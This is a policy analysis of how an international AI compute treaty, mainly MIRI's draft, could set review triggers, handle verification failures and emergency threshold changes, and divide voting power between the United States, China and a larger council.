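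### The parts of a trigger

Nie and Schultz (2011), in *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, studied triggers in plans for American public land and wildlife. They describe a trigger as a type of "pre-negotiated commitment", in which an agency states in advance what it will do, and when, if monitoring produces a certain result. For example, an agency might promise to stop logging in part of a forest if the number of nesting owls there falls below 50.

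An update trigger for a compute regime has five parts:

- the indicator, which is what somebody measures
- the source, meaning who measures it and with what data
- the value that sets the trigger off
- the deadline for officials to act
- the default, which takes effect if they miss the deadline

The table gives an example for each of four events that could start a review. Its values and deadlines are illustrative.

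| Event | Indicator | Source | Value | Deadline | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training becomes more efficient | Least compute with which any model reaches a fixed test score | The regime's technical body | A 1.7-fold fall since the last review | 6 months | The threshold falls by the same factor |
| A model below the threshold shows a dangerous capability | Score on agreed tests | The technical body's evaluators | The score of a chosen model trained above the threshold | 30 days | Approval of similar runs stops |
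| Verification fails | Test runs that a monitor misses | Inspectors | 4 out of 20 | 7 days | The operator switches the chips off |
| A better method is ready | Test runs that the new method catches | Engineers from both governments | 19 out of 20 at each of three sites | 6 months | Inspectors keep the old method |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that European, American and British authorities have relied on companies' own figures for training compute, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check them. If the figures are wrong, a review trigger based on them might never go off, or might go off by mistake.

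If the old threshold stays in force after the deadline, governments that want a stricter rule have to negotiate for it, while a government that prefers a weak rule only has to wait. If the threshold falls automatically, the government that prefers a weak rule has to persuade the others to stop the reduction.

### Trends in training efficiency

A ban needs an indicator of how much compute a given capability requires. The technical body could choose a fixed test score and record the compute used by the smallest training run that reaches it. If that figure was 10^24 FLOP at the last review and is 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP now, the compute required has fallen 1.7-fold, enough to set off the trigger in the table.

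The number of models a rule covers would be a more useful trigger if the rule is meant to pick out the most advanced models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. The yearly increase is also growing, so an office that staffed for last year's increase would fall behind. A trigger set at 20 models above the EU threshold, the most that the European Commission's outside experts wanted to cover, would have gone off by 2025.

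Dutch water planners have faced similar choices about indicators in the Delta Programme, which prepares the Netherlands for floods and droughts. Under an approach called adaptive policy pathways, they take modest measures now, map out larger ones for later, and monitor "signposts" to decide when to move from one to the next. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) distinguishes signposts of outside change, such as sea level, from signposts of how well a policy is working, such as flood damage. Sea level often gives an earlier and clearer signal, but flood damage may be more convincing to the people who have to act.

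Training efficiency can give early warning, but officials might doubt that reaching some test score with less compute puts anyone in danger. They would find it much harder to dismiss a dangerous model trained below the threshold, though by then the model would exist. It makes sense to monitor both training efficiency and the models trained below the threshold.

A trend is also little help with a sudden jump like the one the transformer brought, which would use up a safety margin of 3 at once. Scher and colleagues write that such an advance could come with little warning, whereas steady progress would give governments plenty of signs that the agreement was becoming unstable.

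### Tests of models below the threshold

Article XIII of MIRI's draft lets the technical body require capability tests for any model trained in a declared run within the treaty's limits. The body uses the results to help decide whether to revise the training thresholds, the cluster limit, the verification rules or the research restrictions. But the article sets no test score that would oblige anyone to reconsider these rules, no deadline and no default.

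Under the draft, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. Drafters could add a rule that pausing a class of runs automatically starts a review of the threshold, and that the pause lasts until the review ends.

Existing models need testing too. Scher and colleagues point out that a newly discovered way of prompting a model could greatly improve its performance on an important test without any further training. Only repeating the test would reveal the change.

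*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues against using tests as the main threshold for regulation because they cannot account for every risk an advanced system might pose. This matters less for a review trigger, since one dangerous result is enough to start a review early, and the scheduled review would still happen if the results were harmless. The score that triggers a review should still be well below the dangerous level. The draft gives the technical body access to partly trained versions of a model, so testing can begin before the run ends.

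### Automated AI research

If AI systems took over much of AI research, algorithms might improve faster and compute thresholds would go out of date sooner. In 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier AI development. Two researchers at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, responded that August by proposing ways governments could prepare.

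In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that if pacing became necessary, the first step would be to specify thresholds at which automated AI research was likely to pose severe risks. Once companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. They could use those resources to make further automation safer or to spread the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. For now they recommend steps that would be worthwhile even if the danger proved small.

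AI companies hold much of the best evidence about automated research and mostly have no duty to disclose it. Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would require them to report some of it. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report if a company's internal model showed, without prompting, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential reports on catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

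Such reports would provide the indicator and the source for a trigger, but a compute regime would have to add the review. That review should cover both the threshold and the interval between reviews. If automation doubled yearly efficiency gains from threefold to sixfold, a ban that needed a review every six months might need one every six weeks.

### When verification fails

Under Article VII of the draft, operators must switch off their chips if the technical body decides that its methods can no longer verify the chips' use with enough assurance. Inspectors or approved devices must then keep confirming that the chips stay off. This shutdown doesn't have to wait for agreement on a better verification method, and operators with idle chips would have a strong incentive to help inspectors find one. An earlier version of the clause, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article VII*, had the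 same default in September 2025. The November draft added the possibility of mechanisms that would let the treaty's Executive Council disable chips remotely.

However, the draft doesn't define how much assurance is enough. The United States and China could also each veto the technical body's decisions, so either might keep its own data centres running after a failed test. A veto would be harder to justify if the two governments had agreed on a numerical threshold beforehand.

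Inspectors could measure how often a monitor misses training runs by having a trusted team carry out known runs and counting the misses. Suppose the monitor is supposed to catch 95% of runs. If it still does, there is only a 1.6% chance that it will miss four or more out of 20. If its detection rate has fallen to 70%, that chance is 89%. Four misses out of 20 would therefore be a reasonable trigger for an early review.

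Shutting down a site over a false alarm is expensive. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so a site with 10,000 of them would have more than $300 million of chips idle. The draft also lets the technical body limit the speed of chips or of the connections between them. A regime could start with those limits if they would prevent the prohibited work, and require a shutdown if the failure continued.

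A definition can also have a gap. A later MIRI analysis, for example, proposed adding a memory criterion to the definition of a covered chip cluster. Scher and colleagues had already suggested that the limit of 16 H100-equivalents might have to be lowered, perhaps to eight, although clusters that small would be harder to find.

### When a better method is ready

A review can also start because monitoring has become easier. The technical body in MIRI's draft would lead research on verification, and a reliable new method could reduce the number of inspections or let operators switch idle chips back on.

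Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms that are secure enough against a capable state that feared the consequences of being caught. Fitting them to existing chips could take another one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips. Because the range is so wide, a review date chosen now would probably be too early or too late, and it would be better to start the review when the mechanisms pass a readiness test.

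A review prompted by a new monitoring device would usually relax the rules, so the default should be to keep the existing method. The device's makers would have reason to call it ready too soon, as would operators who wanted fewer inspectors. Engineers from both governments should try to defeat the device before the review begins.

### Choosing the trigger value

Haasnoot and colleagues start from the point at which a policy would stop meeting its goals and subtract the lead time, which is how long the next measure takes to study, prepare and carry out. The result is the latest point at which officials can decide, and the signal should ideally come earlier.

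The same reasoning works for a compute threshold. As before, k is the safety margin, g is the yearly improvement in training efficiency, and L is the decision lag in years. The need for compute will fall by a factor of g^L while officials prepare the new threshold. The trigger should therefore go off when the fall since the last review's evidence reaches:

V = k ÷ g^L

With k = 3, g = 3 and a lag of six months, V is 3 ÷ 1.73, or about 1.7.

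| Yearly improvement (g) | Margin of 3, lag of 6 months | Margin of 10, lag of 6 months | Margin of 3, lag of 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| 6 times | 1.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 16 times | No value is low enough | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 60 times | No value is low enough | 1.3 | 2.0 |

If the formula gives 1 or less, the trigger would have to go off before anything had changed. A trigger cannot make up for a decision that takes too long, because it only replaces the wait for a scheduled review.

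If the technical body measured progress only every three months, the indicator could pass the trigger value just after one reading, and nobody would notice until the next. Using nine months in the formula instead of six allows for this delay and lowers the trigger value in the first example from 1.7 to 1.3.

### False alarms and late alarms

A value of 1.3 would be hard to distinguish from measurement error. Suppose the technical body takes a reading every month, and errors push it over the trigger value 5% of the time when the true figure is still acceptable. If a single reading starts a review, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. Requiring two consecutive readings over the value lowers the chance to 2.6%.

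If the true figure has passed the value and each reading has an 80% chance of showing it, a single-reading rule will trigger a review after an average of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 readings. A rule that needs two in a row will take an average of (1 + 0.8) ÷ 0.8², or about 2.8 readings.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average wait for a true alarm | Chance of a true alarm within two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
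| One reading over the value | 46% | 1.25 months | 96% |
| Two consecutive readings over the value | 2.6% | 2.8 months | 64% |

During the extra wait of about 1.6 months, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by another 13% if training efficiency improved threefold a year, or by 30% if it improved 16-fold. Raising the trigger value would likewise reduce false alarms but delay detection. If the errors followed a bell curve, a value high enough to cut false alarms from single readings to 2.6% a year would also take about 2.8 readings to detect the change.

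The two-reading rule lets staff start preparing after the first reading. Haasnoot and colleagues similarly distinguish weak signals, which justify more study, from strong signals that a policy is likely to fail. The Delta Programme started more research when early signs suggested that sea level might rise faster than planners had assumed, but it didn't yet change its plan.

This calculation assumes that errors in successive readings are independent. A flawed test could give the same wrong result every month, so a different test or data source would provide better confirmation than a second reading from the same test.

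The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what action an alarm triggers. Suppose a review costs $2 million and skipping a necessary one causes $50 million in losses. A review is then worthwhile if the chance that it is needed exceeds 4%. Shutting down a data centre costs much more, so it needs stronger evidence unless the possible harm is also much greater. Engineers can estimate the error rates, but governments have to decide how to weigh the losses. AI companies would bear much of the cost of false alarms, while much of the risk from missed alarms would fall on the public.

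### Inspections without an accusation

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also propose using triggers to start inspections. A global network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that companies volunteer. A computing anomaly would automatically lead to an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. They argue that governments have historically not requested formal challenge inspections when the violator had the support of a great power.

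Under MIRI's draft, a challenge inspection needs consensus in the Executive Council. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. An automatic trigger would remove that veto. The draft's rule that inspectors must get access within 24 hours would still be useful.

The Uppsala proposal does not specify how to calibrate the trigger, which would be difficult. Suppose a country has 500 monitored sites, and each has a 1% chance of producing a false anomaly in any month. Inspectors would receive about 60 false alarms a year, but the draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each member's territory. Requiring two consecutive anomalies would cut the false alarms to fewer than one a year if the errors were independent. But a site with 10,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2.3 days, so the run might cause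 only one anomalous monthly reading. A two-reading rule for inspections would therefore need readings at least once a day.

### How automatic a trigger should be

Automatic triggers may be useful because regulators often leave old rules alone. IRGC's *A short introdution to Planned Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2015) quotes the abstract of a 2010 survey of American environmental, health and safety rules by Lawrence McCray and two colleagues. They identified five programmes that tried to update their policies routinely, in areas including air pollution, aircraft safety and drug safety. They called this approach planned adaptation and found it to be rare. It requires regulators to revise rules when new evidence appears and also to gather better evidence, much as Article XIII would have the technical body test models.

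Agreeing on a trigger in advance makes an agency more certain to act, according to the journal article *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management*. It can also make strict policies easier to accept. The Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions suggests that coastal communities worried about burdening property owners may prefer a series of steps with predetermined thresholds. A government might likewise accept a very low compute threshold more readily if the threshold took effect only after tests had shown a need for it. These examples come from domestic policy, where courts and legislatures can put pressure on an agency, but no court could make the United States or China honour a trigger.

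Developers could also manipulate the indicator. A company that wanted to avoid a lower threshold could train its model to do badly on the chosen test, or hide its most efficient training run. Secret tests would make this harder, but other governments might not trust results they could not examine.

Tests also become less useful as models approach full marks. Reviewers could still measure the compute needed to reach a fixed score, but that score would become a weaker indicator of danger. They would have to move to a harder test and convert the trigger value, which would give governments something new to dispute. Running the old and new tests side by side for a while could make the change easier.

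Some participants in the Delta Programme doubted that the extra monitoring was worthwhile, since officials already updated the plans every six years. That objection is stronger for a compute regime with reviews every six months, because a trigger could bring the next review forward by six months at most, but much weaker for a treaty that reviews its rules every three years.

Governments are likely to resist obligations that take effect without their consent. In the Novichok case, a trigger could have shortened the seven months before anyone proposed a change, but Russia could still have objected to the proposal. An automatic review is the easiest obligation to accept, because governments keep control of the result. They would probably accept automatic inspections or lower thresholds only if these required specific evidence and were temporary, like the 30-day emergency changes in MIRI's draft.

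## Who changes the rules, and how fast

Both versions of MIRI's draft treaty let the head of the technical staff change a compute threshold at once in an emergency. The change lasts thirty days and needs approval to continue. Under the first version, a majority of a 15-country council could keep a lower threshold in force, while under the second, either the United States or China could end it.

### One emergency power, two councils

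*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the September 2025 version from If Anyone Builds It, gives the five permanent members of the UN Security Council seats on an Executive Council. A conference of all member states elects ten more countries for two-year terms. The writers caution that they are not well versed in international law. In the November version, Scher and colleagues replace this body with a council of the United States and China, which can later add members.

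In both versions, the Director-General leads the technical staff and proposes changes to technical rules. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of a covered chip cluster or the boundaries of restricted research.

To keep such a change beyond thirty days, the 15-member council first spends 24 hours looking for consensus. If that fails, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes can be enough. In the two-member council, both governments have to approve.

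Scher and colleagues chose the smaller council partly for speed, since fewer governments have to agree to a change. They also think no AI agreement is viable without both countries. The smaller council is faster only when those two countries agree.

### A dangerous model below the limit

Suppose the technical staff test several models trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and find that the models can automate much of AI research. The treaty bans only runs above 10^24 FLOP, so the models are legal. A site with 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed could train another in 17 hours. The Director-General therefore lowers the limit to 10^23.

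| Time | September version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The lower limit applies, and the staff can pause similar runs | The same, and American or Chinese inspectors can each refuse to approve a new run |
| Day 30 | The limit stays if a majority of the council has voted for it | The limit stays if both governments have approved it |
| Day 90 | The limit is still in force, and an amendment that the council recommended on day 1 can pass if no member state has rejected it | The limit is still in force, and the two governments could have amended the treaty at any time |
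| If one power objects | The others can outvote it | The limit returns to 10^24 by day 31, but the other power can still refuse new runs |

On day 1, the staff must also handle runs that developers have already reported. In the September version, a developer may go ahead if the agency has not responded within 30 days, so a run could go ahead during the emergency because staff overlooked the report. The November version instead requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

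The council then has to judge the evidence. Under the September version, the agency keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation, and these runs were legal, so the information would stay confidential. The agency may give governments a summary of its tests, and the Director-General can release more if that may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. Otherwise, fifteen governments might vote on a summary after one day of discussion. In the November version, the United States and China receive everything the technical body collects or produces. But neither can examine a model it did not train unless the owner agrees, so a government that doubts the finding may be unable to repeat the test.

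A government could have good reasons for doubt. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) discusses the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. He recommends tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. Such a trial could easily take more than thirty days, so the emergency limit could lapse before the best evidence arrived.

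By day 90, governments may also want to control how people use the dangerous models that already exist. A lower training limit cannot do that, so the treaty would probably need an amendment. Under the September version, every member state has to accept an amendment, although the council can recommend one and treat 90 days without a rejection as acceptance. Under the November version, an amendment takes effect as soon as the United States and China agree, even if every other member opposes it. This makes the November version faster if the two countries agree, but weaker if they don't.

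### If one power objects

A power that loses the vote in the 15-member council remains bound by the lower limit. It could ignore the limit or leave the treaty with twelve months' notice.

An objection from either member of the two-member council ends the emergency limit by day 31. The limit could end much sooner, because each member can veto the technical body's decisions and the draft doesn't exempt emergency changes. Scher and colleagues comment that the body's rapid decisions must survive a veto. If they want the limit to be secure for the full thirty days, the text should bar vetoes during that time.

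A country that vetoes a lower limit still cannot make new declared runs go ahead. Suppose China rejects the lower limit and a Chinese company wants to train a model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The veto formally restores the old limit, but American inspectors at the site can still withhold approval for that individual run. Chinese inspectors can do the same in the United States.

Lowering the training limit does nothing about clusters too small to monitor. Sixteen H100s at half their peak speed need about four years for a run of 10^24 FLOP but only 14 months for one of 3 × 10^23. To restore the four years, the Director-General would have to lower the cluster limit to about five H100s. A developer can obey a lower training limit immediately by not starting a run, but a lower cluster limit requires people to find and move equipment, which takes longer than the thirty days an emergency change lasts.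 The draft gives governments 120 days to find and move covered clusters when the treaty starts. If they needed as long again, the emergency change would expire 90 days before they finished.

### Majority or consensus

A voting rule can fail by ending a justified reduction or by keeping an unjustified one. Suppose governments judge independently, and each has an 80% chance of supporting a justified reduction and a 20% chance of supporting an unjustified one.

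| Who must support the reduction | Chance of keeping a justified one | Chance of keeping an unjustified one |
|---|---|---|
| Both the United States and China | 64% | 4% |
| Either of the two | 96% | 36% |
| 8 of 15 members | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 10 of 15 members | 94% | 0.01% |

The larger council does much better in this example mainly because the example assumes 15 independent judgements. If most members followed the US or Chinese government, the council would have little more independent judgement than those two governments alone.

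If the treaty has two members, it could require only one of them to support a reduction. If half of the technical staff's findings are right, this rule is better than requiring both members' support whenever losing a justified reduction does more harm than keeping an unjustified one. If only one finding in ten is right, losing a justified reduction has to do more than nine times as much harm as keeping an unjustified one. Anyone who thinks a dangerous model could be fatal will readily accept that either condition holds. Others will worry more about pointless restrictions, and Scher and colleagues want a careful review process to protect against overzealous officials.

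### Silence, expiry and the direction of change

Neither version makes it consistently harder to loosen a rule than to tighten it. In the September version, a simple majority can raise the training limit for everyone, while an exception for one activity, such as medical technology, needs a two-thirds majority. Governments that wanted to permit one large medical training run might find it easier to raise the general limit.

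The November version has a different inconsistency. The technical body can grant an exception, even for a run above 10^24 FLOP, and the exception stands unless the United States or China vetoes it. An emergency reduction, however, lapses unless both governments approve it. In both cases, a government that does nothing, perhaps because its officials cannot agree, allows larger runs.

The Director-General may be able to keep an emergency reduction from lapsing after thirty days by starting an ordinary reduction alongside it on day 1. Ordinary changes to the technical rules appear to stand unless one of the two powers vetoes them, so a government that wanted the old limit back would have to object openly instead of letting the thirty days run out.

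A simpler remedy would be to keep an emergency reduction in force until both governments agreed to lift it. One government's support would then be enough to tighten the rules but not to loosen them. The two governments would also have to decide what evidence justifies lifting the reduction. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that developers should have to provide evidence of safety, rather than governments having to prove danger. But according to the UK's AI Security Institute, current tests cannot certify that a system is safe, so requiring such proof before lifting a reduction could make every temporary reduction permanent.

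The drafters could instead let a reduction stay in force until a joint team has repeated the tests, up to a limit of perhaps 180 days. That would allow time for a slower trial and still protect governments from an irreversible mistake.

### Why governments choose agreements that expire

Governments may accept a rule they are unsure about if they know they can renegotiate it. Barbara Koremenos (2001) models this choice in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*. In the model, countries must decide whether to sign an agreement without knowing how it will divide the gains between them. They can limit its duration, see how it works and then renegotiate. The terms they choose affect whether they sign and whether they later break the agreement.

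In a simplified example with invented numbers, two countries expect a compute treaty to produce gains worth 10 units a year. One will get 8 and the other 2, but neither knows which it will be. Over 12 years, a permanent agreement would give a country either 96 units or 24. If the agreement instead expires after three years and the countries renegotiate an equal split, losing 5 units each in the process, a country gets either 64 or 46. The average falls from 60 to 55, but the worst result rises from 24 to 46. A cautious government might sign only the second agreement. The country that did well in the first three years would accept the equal split because the old terms were about to end.

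*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) describes limits on an agreement's duration as a kind of insurance. It predicts that countries will choose these limits more often when uncertainty is greater and when they are more averse to risk, and less often when the limits are more burdensome. The paper reports that these predictions held up well in a test on a random sample of agreements.

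The NPT began with such a trial period. Its members first agreed to a 25-year term, then extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. But uncertainty only partly explains how long agreements last. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the laws and institutions that already exist when countries negotiate also have a significant influence.

Both MIRI versions have unlimited duration. This seems at odds with the theory, since few subjects are as uncertain as AI, but the drafters have a good reason, because large training runs would become legal again if the whole treaty expired. They could get much of the benefit of a limited duration by putting expiry dates on the thresholds alone, with stricter ones taking effect if these lapse. Short-lived thresholds need not suggest weak commitment. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, criticises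 another scholar for treating an agreement's durability as a sign of how serious its parties are.

The treaty is also less useful as insurance if governments cannot tell what it has achieved. If no dangerous model appears in three years, the limit may have worked, or AI progress may have been slow anyway. The technical body's tests of permitted models would help distinguish these explanations, so the parties should have the results before they renegotiate.

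The option to leave also gives countries flexibility, but MIRI's draft attaches severe consequences to leaving. A departing country must give up its covered clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. It may also face military action if there is credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a country that expects to become more powerful gives up opportunities when it accepts such terms. If China expected its chip industry to catch up, for example, it might want more say in later changes in return for giving up an easy exit.

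### How other proposals divide the decision

Researchers who favour an international agreement disagree widely about the compute threshold at which regulation should begin. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, it ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference. Researchers also disagree about how often to revise the threshold. Miotti and Wasil would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think revisions may be necessary every couple of months. Diplomats could manage an annual review, but revising the threshold every couple of months would almost certainly require them to delegate the decision to technical staff.

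Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The institutes could stop a dangerous model without first changing the threshold, but only if the model was above it. If the threshold were 10^24 FLOP, the models in the example above would not be audited until somebody lowered it.

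In Daley's narrower agreement between the United States and China, a jointly governed technical secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access to a site if the evidence suggested a violation. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Because the agreement would only require countries to declare and monitor large runs, a dispute over the threshold would leave them with less warning but would not decide whether a dangerous run was legal.

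The most recent proposal is a two-part article from November 2026 by Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. It is unconfirmed who would update a threshold under this model.

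If Martin and Kelly are right about restraint, a veto is less dangerous because both governments would usually support a justified reduction, though they could still disagree about which reductions were justified. The argument is also weaker if one country expects a lead in AI to bring a lasting advantage. Daley points out that such a country would have little reason to take part even in monitoring.

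The Indian Express column *AI global governance needs China to sign on* uses the UN's talks on cyber security to argue that consensus is too slow for AI. A group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, and the UN process that followed is still non-binding. The column proposes binding national laws for AI companies, with international verification of computing only for the most capable systems. National regulators could then change some thresholds themselves, though two countries could end up with different ones for the same risk.

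The column also reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI at the UN Security Council in September 2026. A council that could outvote the United States has little chance under that policy. A veto would remove one American objection, but perhaps not the objection to having an international body at all.

### Consent, bargaining and deadlock

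Critics can object that emergency powers bind countries to rules they never accepted. A government might ratify a limit of 10^24 FLOP and find a month later that its companies have to obey a limit of 10^23. Defenders can reply that the government also ratified the procedure, which specifies what the Director-General may change and ends any change after thirty days unless the council approves it. Members of the Montreal Protocol already accept adjustments that they voted against.

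In the November version, this reply is fairly good for the United States and China but much weaker for everyone else. Other members cannot vote on thresholds or even on amendments, and they would lose their large clusters if they left. The treaty could protect them better by capping an emergency reduction at, say, a factor of ten, and by requiring a vote of all members before an amendment could add new duties.

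Any change could also reopen the original bargain. A lower cluster limit would cost a country with many small data centres more than one with a few large ones. The government that lost out might demand concessions such as looser export controls, turning a technical update into a trade negotiation. The parties can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on a formula for the threshold and on the tests that feed into it. The theory of limited duration also suggests that some renegotiation is worthwhile, because countries may refuse to join an agreement they cannot correct. But a formula only covers foreseen changes, so the governments would have to bargain again if a new training method made FLOP a poor measure of danger.

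The strongest objection to the November version is that a veto can freeze an outdated threshold. The veto also stops either country from weakening the limits alone, and inspectors can still refuse individual runs. Neither protection covers small undeclared clusters, whose owners don't need anyone's approval. If an emergency reduction stayed in force until both countries agreed to lift it, the veto would protect against those clusters too. But a government that expected to lose from such reductions would be less likely to sign.
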